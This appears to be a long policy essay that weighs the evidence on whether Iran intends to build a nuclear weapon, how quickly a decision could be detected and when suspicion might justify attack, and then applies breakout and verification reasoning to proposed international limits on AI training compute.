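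The ratio in parentheses is 1.33 for the detonators and 16 for the cold test. Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent signs like the detonators would raise the estimate from 30 to 64 percent. If all five came from one document, the estimate might rise little above the 36 percent that a single sign would justify, so the agency's efforts to find separate sources mattered more than the number of pages it held.

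Doubts about authenticity also make a strong sign less informative. Suppose that when a state has not prepared a cold test, there is a one in five chance of a forged or mistaken report that it has. For 84 percent of builders and 24 percent of hedgers, the analyst would then receive a report of preparations, and the estimated probability that the state is a builder would rise to only 60 percent instead of 87. Iran's claim of forgery is therefore a reasonable defense in principle, but much of the evidence has some independent support, which weakens that defense.

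The table sorts the Iranian evidence by how well each item distinguishes a state building a weapon from one that was hedging. The ratings are matters of judgment.

| Evidence | Period | Could a hedger show it too? | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale implosion tests and plans for a cold test | 2003 | Rarely; this is late work on a specific device | High |
| Uranium neutron sources, tested with explosives | 2003 | Rarely | High |
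| Detailed studies of a nuclear payload for a missile | 2002–2003 | Sometimes, though seldom in such detail | High if the documents are genuine |
| A secret uranium conversion plant | 1999–2003 | Yes, to keep a supply outside safeguards | Moderate |
| Computer models of a nuclear device | Before 2004 and 2005–2009 | Yes; Narang expects some theoretical work | Moderate |
| Bridgewire detonators and dual-use purchases | Mostly before 2004 | Often, and so could a state with no interest in a bomb | Low |
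| Stored equipment and nuclear material | 2009–2018 | Yes; it preserves the option | Low |
| Cleared sites | 2003–2021 | Yes, to hide past violations | Low |

### Before 2003, up to 2009, and since

The evidence from before the end of 2003 is strong. The missile studies, explosives tests and neutron sources are the most revealing items, and they support one another because they all suit the same kind of device. If the agency's 2025 findings are right, Iran was trying to build a weapon at that time rather than hedging. Much of the evidence still depends on documents from Israel and other governments, but inspectors confirmed that two of the workshops existed, collected the uranium particles themselves, and found the gap in the laboratory's accounts through their own measurements.

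The agency has only fragmentary evidence for 2004 to 2009. Its firmest finding is that Iran modeled a nuclear device on computers between 2005 and 2009. The agency saw the models and some of the results, and noticed that parts of the text and some of the parameters resembled papers that Iranian researchers had published. The same people may have written both, although a forger could have borrowed from the published papers. Iran denied that anyone had done such modeling.

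The other findings from this period are less certain. One member state reported a four-year program, starting in about 2006, to validate a neutron source. Two others reported that Iran had experimented after 2003 with a smaller version of its hemispherical explosives system, though for non-nuclear purposes. These reports suggest an effort to preserve and improve knowledge more than a push to finish a weapon. However, the agency warned in 2011 that it had less information about the years after 2003 and understood them less well. Part of the apparent decline in activity may therefore reflect governments collecting less information.

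The agency's public findings contain almost nothing about weapon work after 2009. In 2015 it had no credible indications of any. In May 2025 it again found no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared structured program. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, quoted that passage with approval in a statement reproduced in *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025). Albright and colleagues object to the word "structured" because it could leave out the smaller, better disguised effort that they believe continued. They are right that the wording allows for such an effort, but the agency has not reported finding one.

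The agency's position did not change after the attacks on Iran. In March 2026, Grossi said that inspectors had not identified "elements of a systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons", according to Dawn's *Atomic agency head says no proof of Iran nuclear weapons programme* (2026). In June, Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported no major changes in the agency's assessment.

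How reassuring this should be depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a weapons effort. Suppose again that the chance of such an effort is 30 percent. If inspectors would detect it nine times out of ten, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If they would detect it one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. The agency's inspectors were never well placed to find a small team working without uranium, and since February 2026 they have done almost no safeguards work in Iran.

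## Whether a decision to build would be detected in time

Detecting a weapons effort helps only if other governments still have time to respond. By early 2025 Iran needed less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb, and probably some months to build the rest of the weapon. It had kept earlier parts of its nuclear program secret for between two and twenty years.

### How long earlier secrets lasted

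| What outsiders missed | When it began | How it came to light | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge research | 1985 | Iran admitted it to the IAEA in 2003 | About 18 years |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | Exiles revealed it in August 2002 | About 2 years |
| Enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2002 according to the Tehran archive, 2007 according to Iran | Iran declared it in September 2009, after Western agencies had found it | 2 to 7 years |
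| Uranium conversion plant at Varamin | 1999 | The archive and uranium particles pointed to it between 2018 and 2020 | About 20 years |
| The halt to weapon work | Fall 2003 | American agencies learned of it in 2007, reportedly from intercepts | Almost 4 years |

The table leaves out any secrets that outsiders never discovered, so it may understate the typical delay. It may also overstate the delay for some sites, because intelligence agencies can know about one long before they announce it. American and allied agencies had been watching Fordow for years before it was publicly revealed in 2009.

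Outsiders were best at detecting large enrichment plants early. When inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003, Iran had installed only about 100 of the 1,000 centrifuges planned for its pilot plant. Fordow began enriching uranium in late 2011, more than two years after it was exposed. Halls for thousands of machines take years to dig, and satellites can photograph the work. Both discoveries therefore left governments time to negotiate, impose sanctions or plan an attack.

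Smaller facilities were much easier to hide. As far as the public record shows, Iran opened, ran and closed the Varamin plant before any inspector knew of it. Goldston calculated that a single cascade would be enough to bring uranium enriched to 60 percent up to weapon grade, so a secret enrichment plant could now be small too.

The 2003 halt is the closest precedent for an order to build, because outsiders had to detect a decision rather than a facility. A restart might be easier to detect than the halt was, because engineers returning to weapon work would have to buy parts, run tests and move uranium, while stopping work leaves fewer traces. But analysts would have to distinguish those signs from the explosives and neutron research that Iran's Defense Ministry already does.

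Each discovery also came from a different source, so it is hard to predict from past successes which source would work next time. In June 2025, the exile group that exposed Natanz said Iran was pursuing a successor to the Amad Plan at six or more sites in Semnan province. Nobody had independently verified the claim, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

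### What inspectors lost after 2021

Early warning was most likely at the declared plants, where inspectors could measure the uranium, but it still depended on how often they visited. If a plant needs seven days to enrich enough uranium for a bomb and inspectors visit every 14 days, an operator who starts at a random moment will finish before the next visit half the time, and one who starts just after a visit will always finish. The IAEA's general goal is to detect the diversion of weapon-usable uranium within a month, which was too slow for Iran by 2025. Unannounced visits and instruments that report continuously can make detection fast enough, and the 2015 deal provided for daily access and electronic monitoring.

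Iran dismantled this system in stages. From February 2021 it let some cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, and in September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. According to Iran International, the European Union told the agency's board in June 2025 that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stock of centrifuges and their rotors. The term means an unbroken record that lets inspectors be sure nothing has gone missing since their last count.

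The EU said that the record of centrifuge production could not be restored. Inspectors have no way to count the rotors a workshop made while it was unmonitored, although they can reweigh a cylinder of uranium. The loss of this record mattered most for covert breakout, because a secret plant would need unrecorded centrifuges. Until June 2025 inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow, so they would probably have detected a diversion there within days or weeks.

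On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Iran responded the same day by announcing a third enrichment plant, which its atomic energy chief said was already built and ready for machines. Inspectors planned to visit the plant, at Isfahan, on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day and made the visit impossible, Reuters reported. The agency still does not know where the plant was or whether it held any uranium. One visit could have established both, though it would not have settled whether anyone was designing a bomb.

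### American judgments from 2024 to June 2025

In February 2024 the US intelligence agencies wrote in their annual threat assessment that Iran was not carrying out the key activities "necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". In a July report to Congress they left that sentence out and wrote instead that Iran had taken steps that "better position it to produce a nuclear device" if it chose to. In a later report they said that Iran was not building a weapon as of 26 September 2024, and again warned that it was better positioned to do so.

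The agencies claimed less in the new wording than in the old. A government can model a warhead, test explosives and study shortcuts without building a weapon, so the agencies could keep saying that Iran wasn't building one while becoming more worried about its research. By the end of President Joe Biden's term, American officials believed Iran was looking into a crude form of nuclear weapon, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a New York Times report. Such a device might be too large for a missile, but Iran could finish it sooner.

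Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March 2025 that the intelligence agencies still assessed that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In the same passage, she said that public discussion of nuclear weapons had become less taboo in Iran, which had probably emboldened those who wanted them. She also called Iran's enriched uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

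Opponents of an attack on Iran quoted the part of Gabbard's testimony about what Iran had decided, and supporters quoted the part about how quickly it could act if it decided differently. The two parts are compatible. Gabbard said the agencies were watching closely for a decision to build a weapon, but she did not say how likely they were to detect one in time, which a president considering an attack most needed to know.

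On 17 June, four days after Israel attacked, Trump was asked about Gabbard's testimony and replied, "I don't care what she said." He thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce one "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. She presented this as consistent with her testimony. Strictly it was, because she was again describing what would follow a decision, but the new wording was much more alarming.

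### Where Israel and the United States differed

Netanyahu said on 13 June that in recent months Iran had taken new steps to weaponize its uranium. He said Iran could have a weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months, if nobody stopped it. The Israeli dossier behind these statements described scientists preparing for an order that Khamenei had not yet given.

The two governments therefore agreed on more of the facts than their public statements suggest. Both knew how much uranium Iran had, because the IAEA had measured it. Both believed that some Iranians were doing research useful for a bomb, and neither had published evidence that Khamenei had ordered one. But Israel also alleged hidden nuclear material and a planned meeting with missile commanders, neither of which appears in the published American judgments. If Israel had good evidence for both claims, the factual gap was larger than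 it looks.

The American and Israeli governments seem to have differed more on how long Iran would need. CNN reported that American analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. Some of the gap between that estimate and Netanyahu's comes from what each counted as a weapon, since a crude device takes less time to build than a missile warhead. Neither government published a probability that Iran would decide to build, so outsiders can't measure how much they disagreed about that.

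The American agencies and Israel's government probably differed most over how much risk to accept. The agencies were willing to watch for a decision to build. Israel's government was unwilling to rely on anyone detecting one, because a few nuclear bombs could destroy a country as small as Israel. Trump joined the war on 22 June although his agencies had announced no finding that Iran had decided to build, which also suggests that tolerance for risk mattered more than facts.

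### The 2026 war and the new supreme leader

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. A truce and a preliminary agreement in June both broke down, and by November the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months.

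Accounts differ on how heavily the second war hit Iran's nuclear sites. The news agency AFP reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) that nuclear facilities had been hit again. Reuters reported in November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (The Jerusalem Post), that neither country had launched major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later strikes were minor.

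Trump has said he went to war partly to keep Iran from getting a bomb. In September he said Iran had been "very close to obtaining it", according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). If he meant that Iran had enough uranium for several weapons, the IAEA's measurements support him. But his agencies had not reported that Iran was assembling a weapon.

On 24 July 2026, The New York Times reported that the American agencies considered Mojtaba Khamenei more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. The agencies based this judgment on public statements and on conversations intercepted before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post. He reportedly wanted a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile, which is much harder to make than the crude device American officials had worried about under Biden.

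American officials said this assessment came from reinterpreting earlier intelligence and that they had collected nothing new since Mojtaba Khamenei took power, according to ANI's *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms*. The intercepts may be good evidence of what he thought before the war, but they are weaker evidence of what he would order now that he is responsible for the consequences and has seen how the United States and Israel respond. The strike that killed Ali Khamenei also wounded Mojtaba, who has stayed hidden ever since and has had little contact with other officials, so the agencies have fewer communications to intercept.

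The same agencies saw no move to restart enrichment or weapon development, but they thought Iran was preserving what the strikes had left, partly by moving centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of them, according to ANI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nobody has said publicly where the machines came from. The loss of centrifuge records made such doubt likely, because inspectors have no list to check the machines against.

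Iran told the IAEA as early as 2021 that it planned to do nuclear work at the mountain, but has refused to let inspectors in. Its Foreign Ministry responded to the July reports by saying that Iran had fully declared its nuclear activities. Iranian commanders reportedly think the site is safe from American bombs. A government would store its centrifuges there whether it wanted to keep them from being destroyed or planned to enrich uranium in secret.

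The United States did not attack Pickaxe Mountain in 2025 or in the campaign that began in 2026, according to Cook (2026) in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*. Trump said on 2 November that American forces "might have to go after" it. On 26 November he said that they would hit the mountain if they struck Iran again, but added, "we haven't seen any real activity there" (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*). Centrifuges in storage would explain both the lack of activity he described and the reports that Iran had moved them. A small cascade running deep underground might also produce little that a satellite could see.

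### The Security Council and the state of access

In early September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council, which the board had last done in 2006. The resolution followed up on the June 2025 finding of noncompliance (Murphy and Irish 2026, *US and allies push IAEA board to report Iran*). The board passed it on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions; China, Russia and Niger voted against it (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*).

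Iran's Foreign Ministry called the IAEA board's resolution "fundamentally irrelevant" and blamed any noncompliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That answers the complaint about access to bombed sites, but not the older one about uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the board had cited the day before the bombing began.

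This referral has had much less effect than the one in 2006, which led to binding demands and then to sanctions. The council is unlikely to act because China and Russia oppose the board's decision and can veto any resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days after the board's vote, they vetoed an American draft on monitoring the sanctions on Iran, although 11 members voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The draft concerned a panel of experts on the sanctions (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

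The council met on 27 October to discuss the referral. Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Grossi used the meeting to ask Iran for immediate access. Three weeks later he told his board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

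The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites. Iran replied that it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspection results to choose targets. That fear is reasonable, because the United States sits on the agency's board and its president was publicly naming a site he might bomb. Iran also complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

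Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, the Associated Press reported. Even the written account of Iran's uranium that the agency has requested might help an enemy choose targets.

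Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is now weak evidence that it intends to build a bomb. Before the attacks, a state with nothing to hide had good reason to admit inspectors, so turning them away was suspicious. Since then, a government that only wants to protect its remaining equipment has almost as much reason to refuse as one that is building a bomb. In June Grossi said of Iran's pledge not to build a weapon that "intentions are not enough" and that an agreement would need very strong verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By December inspectors had no way to check whether Iran was keeping that pledge.

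### When suspicion justifies an attack

A government that cannot be sure may make either of two mistakes. It may attack a state that was not going to build a weapon, at a cost of C_false. Or it may hold back from one that was, at a cost of C_miss. Let p be the probability that the state will build a weapon unless someone attacks it. Holding back then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Attacking is cheaper when:

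p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a government considers a missed weapon four times as bad as a needless attack, its threshold for attacking is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two governments that both put the probability at 30 percent could therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on every fact, which may be close to what happened in 2025.

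Under a 20 percent threshold, a government would also attack states with only a 20 percent chance of building a weapon, and four out of five of those states would not have built one.

The simple rule assumes that an attack always works, that it doesn't change what the target wants, and that the choice is between attacking now and never attacking. None of these assumptions held for Iran. The table relaxes them, using invented numbers, and keeps the four-to-one ratio.

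| Assumption | Threshold for attacking |
|---|---|
| The simple rule | 20 percent |
| An attack prevents the weapon only half the time | 33 percent |
| A needless attack has a one in four chance of leading the target to build a weapon | 33 percent |
| A government that waits has a three in four chance of seeing the decision in time to stop it | 50 percent |
| All three together | 80 percent |

In the second row, attacking a real builder avoids only half of C_miss, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2). In the third, the loss from a needless attack is 1 plus a quarter of 4, or 2, so the threshold is 2 / (2 + 4). In the fourth, waiting fails only in the quarter of cases where a decision to build would go undetected, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1). That row assumes a later attack would work as well as an immediate one.

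The chance of timely detection can matter as much as the consequences of attacking or waiting. When Iran removed the cameras, it made waiting riskier for its enemies, which lowered the level of suspicion at which an attack would look justified to them. The attack then ended most inspections, which lowered that level again. By this reasoning, Iran's enemies have more reason to strike on weak evidence now than they had in early 2025, unless they think another strike would be less effective.

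The rule also doesn't account for whether an attack is lawful. The UN Charter permits force in self-defense against an armed attack, and many lawyers reject preventive strikes against a threat that may never materialize. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes of June 2025 illegal. A government can also lower its threshold by leaving the deaths of the other country's citizens out of C_false.

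### The error over Iraq

Iraq is the best-documented case of a government acting on a false alarm. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the evidence unconvincing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

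The mistake did far more harm than the officials who favored war had expected. Nearly 4,500 American troops died. Iraq Body Count, which tallies deaths from press and official records, has documented well over 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths from violence. A government that bases C_false only on the planned length of a campaign will set its threshold too low. Length may also understate the harm from the June 2025 attack on Iran, which lasted 12 days but was followed eight months later by a much longer war.

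American analysts had also made the opposite mistake in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear weapons program much larger than intelligence agencies had suspected. Analysts were reluctant to miss another program, and in 2002 they gave too little weight to the possibility that Iraq no longer had one.

Waiting was also a better option in 2003 than Washington acknowledged. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". The invasion began less than two weeks later. Each further month of inspections would have made a hidden program less likely, and inspections cost little compared with a war.

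Iraq had no enrichment plants and no stock of highly enriched uranium in 2003, whereas Iran had both, and inspectors had weighed its uranium. Nobody could therefore be as wrong about Iran's capability as the agencies had been about Iraq's. But the agencies could misjudge just as badly whether Iran's leaders had decided to use that capability, and if they missed such a decision, they would have had less time to correct the error.

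### Whether attacks create the intent they were meant to stop

The chance that an attack will push its target toward building a bomb is one of the hardest numbers in the rule to estimate. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack set off a new, secret weapons program, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Syria, by contrast, is not known to have tried to replace the reactor that Israel destroyed there in 2007.

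Iranian officials had predicted that an attack would change their policy. Iran International reported that Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said several times before the 2025 war that Iran could already make weapons and would revise its doctrine if its existence were threatened. Such statements were partly meant to deter an attack, so they are not a reliable guide to Iran's plans. But later events have been consistent with them. Shamkhani said the 2025 war showed that Iran should have acquired a bomb, and Araghchi has said that Khamenei's decree against nuclear weapons no longer exists.

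The American agencies also think the killing of Ali Khamenei intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. American officials told The New York Times that Iranians who saw a bomb as the only way to deter the United States and Israel may now have a stronger position. This is plausible because Iran had stopped short of a weapon and its enemies attacked it anyway.

Israel, however, says that Iran was already moving toward a weapon before anyone attacked. Mojtaba Khamenei's reported interest in a bomb predates the war, which gives this claim some support. The war may not have changed his mind, but it brought him to power in place of his father, whom the agencies considered more cautious. An attack can therefore make a government more willing to build a weapon by changing who leads it, even if no one in the government changes their views.

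Iran's actions have been more reassuring than its officials' statements. According to the American assessments, the strikes might have set Iran back only six months if it had begun repairs and restarted enrichment immediately. It had apparently not restarted enrichment by July 2026. Its leaders may have held back because they did not want a bomb, because they hoped for a deal, or because they expected the United States to bomb whatever they rebuilt. If they held back out of fear, the attacks delayed a weapon without removing the desire for one, and Iran's restraint would depend on its leaders continuing to believe they would be caught.

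The public evidence shows that the attacks reduced Iran's nuclear capabilities and probably increased the number of its leaders who want a bomb. It does not show that Iran has decided to build one. Such a decision would now be harder to detect than at any time since inspectors first entered Natanz in 2003.

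## What an AI agreement could permit and what it could forbid

As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on AI training. Such a limit would need the consent of the United States and China, which have agreed on much less. When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 25 September, they agreed only to continue an "AI dialogue" and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

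*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks modest, with an exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control-style deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) favors an agreement to slow AI development but warns that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Researchers outside government have done most of the detailed drafting.

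### The most detailed proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft treaty, and it includes a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and its main limit is 10²⁴, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. It measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

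| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |
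| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

The main limit on training computation is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much. States could still run existing models, leave data centers in private hands, buy new chips and develop AI for specific jobs such as diagnosing disease. They would give up work on more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

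Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Some also limit operations per second, which restricts the machines themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which development may continue if the models, their security and the developer's management pass audits.

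*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes Plan A, a proposal for a pause from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could enforce such rules now. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and his MIRI colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately.

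The two positions are closer than they seem, and Scher worked on both texts. The MIRI draft lets inspectors work inside data centers and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The Oxford group looks for methods that would also protect military and commercial secrets. An agreement today would therefore require governments to accept much more intrusion than they would prefer.

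### Latent capability in AI

For AI, latent capability is whatever would let a state complete a forbidden training run if it decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran counted and capped centrifuges, even though they have both civilian and military uses. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. That describes the dual-use problem fairly, but the limits on centrifuges show that it is not a decisive objection. How far the comparison between AI and centrifuges holds depends on the type of capability.

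| AI capability | Closest nuclear counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Centrifuges | The same chips also run finished models for paying customers |
| Electric power | Power for an enrichment plant | Large-scale training needs far more, so it is harder to hide |
| Staff | Centrifuge engineers and weapon designers | Most work openly for private companies on permitted products |
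| Training methods | Centrifuge and weapon designs | A better method can cut the computation needed without new equipment |
| Data | Natural uranium | Training does not use it up, and anyone who holds it can copy it |
| Stored models | Enriched uranium | A copy fits on a disk, and inspectors cannot confirm that none remain |

Chips and centrifuges can both be reused after a run. But a centrifuge plant also needs uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and a training run has no comparable material. It uses electricity and time and leaves behind a computer file. An inspector who arrived the next day would find the same chips in the same racks.

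The forbidden act may also be only a longer version of a permitted one. Under the MIRI draft, a company could get approval for a training run of just under 10²⁴ operations and then break the treaty by letting the run continue past the limit. When Iran went from 20 to 60 percent enrichment at Fordow, it used similar centrifuges, but a sample of the gas would have revealed the change. A training run that exceeds the limit differs from a lawful one only in its total number of operations, so inspectors need a reliable record of what the chips have done.

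A stored model resembles Iran's 60 percent uranium because most of the work is already done. For this reason, the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training. Without that limit, a state could take a model trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations and keep improving it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the leading openly released models take up only about a terabyte and that developers save many copies during ordinary training. A state that had deleted every copy of a model would therefore have no way to prove it.

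A state can copy a trained AI model and run it as often as it likes, whereas it can use a bomb only once. Barnett writes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. If inspectors discovered a dangerous model after its training had finished, controls on large data centers would no longer be enough to contain it.

The most serious difference between the two cases is the effect of new knowledge. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Iran's engineers also shortened breakout time by designing better centrifuges, but Iran then had to build and install thousands of them, while a new training method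 can be a change in software.

Some differences make AI easier to control than uranium enrichment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts, whereas a small centrifuge cascade could run in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government would struggle to move many of those people into a secret project without anyone noticing.

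### How long a breakout would take

Breakout here means completing a training run above the agreed limit. The time it takes is:

breakout time = training computation ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 percent utilization. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes 289 days.

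| Number of chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures assume chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. The H100 works about twice as fast when it calculates with less precise numbers, which developers now often use in training. Scher and colleagues assume this faster mode and 50 percent utilization, which would cut the 29 days to 12. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100, so 100,000 of them could finish in about 5 days.

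Training runs have grown too. Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, but outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI earlier measured growth of four to five times a year. If that rate continued, the largest runs would now exceed 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 B200s about 51 days.

Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in seven hours, too fast for other governments to respond. But a model just above the limit would probably not be dangerous in itself. If a dangerous one needed 10²⁷ operations, the same cluster would need 289 days to train it, and governments that noticed when it passed the limit would have most of that time to act. The 2015 deal created a similar margin by capping enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below weapon grade. Scher and colleagues set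 their limit so low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

Better methods would shrink this margin, even though a run of 10²⁷ operations would take as long as before. The dangerous level in this example is 1,000 times the limit. If methods improved threefold each year, a run at the limit would produce a dangerous model after a little over six years. If they improved sixtyfold each year, it would take about 20 months. The MIRI draft bans research partly to prevent this, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

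Adding chips lawfully also shortens breakout. If a state doubled its computing capacity every six months during a pause, a run that took 289 days at the start would take 72 days a year later. Gan models the effect of this growth on two rival countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. The trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. These times fall more slowly than the length of the 289-day run because the model assumes that quadrupling research computation only doubles the pace of progress.

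In Gan's main example, the agreement would stop being worth its cost after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A shorter catch-up time means inspectors must detect cheating sooner, which costs more, and neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the pause.

The payoffs behind these dates are invented, so the dates deserve little confidence. In Gan's own simulation, a trailing country that cheated would pass the paused leader but still lose the longer race, so cheating would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful. A more reliable general conclusion is that a pause that allows chips to accumulate needs faster detection in its second year than in its first.

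### Limiting capacity

An agreement could limit the machines themselves, as the 2015 deal did with centrifuges. A cap on each state's chips, or on its total operations per second, would make breakout slow whatever its leaders wanted. Inspectors would count equipment and wouldn't need to decide what a particular computing run was for.

A capacity limit also offers some protection if the agreement collapses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice. If an AI agreement had the same clause and no limit on capacity, a state with 100,000 chips could leave lawfully and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations a month later. A state without the chips would first have to obtain them. Scher and colleagues estimate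 that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

At the speed and utilization in the table, a state could have only about 8,000 chips if a run of 10²⁶ operations were to take a year, and only about 80 if a run of 10²⁴ operations were to take that long. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. A limit tight enough to guarantee a year's warning would therefore shut down most of the AI services that people already use. Iran gave up much less in 2015, since it lost almost no electricity by removing centrifuges.

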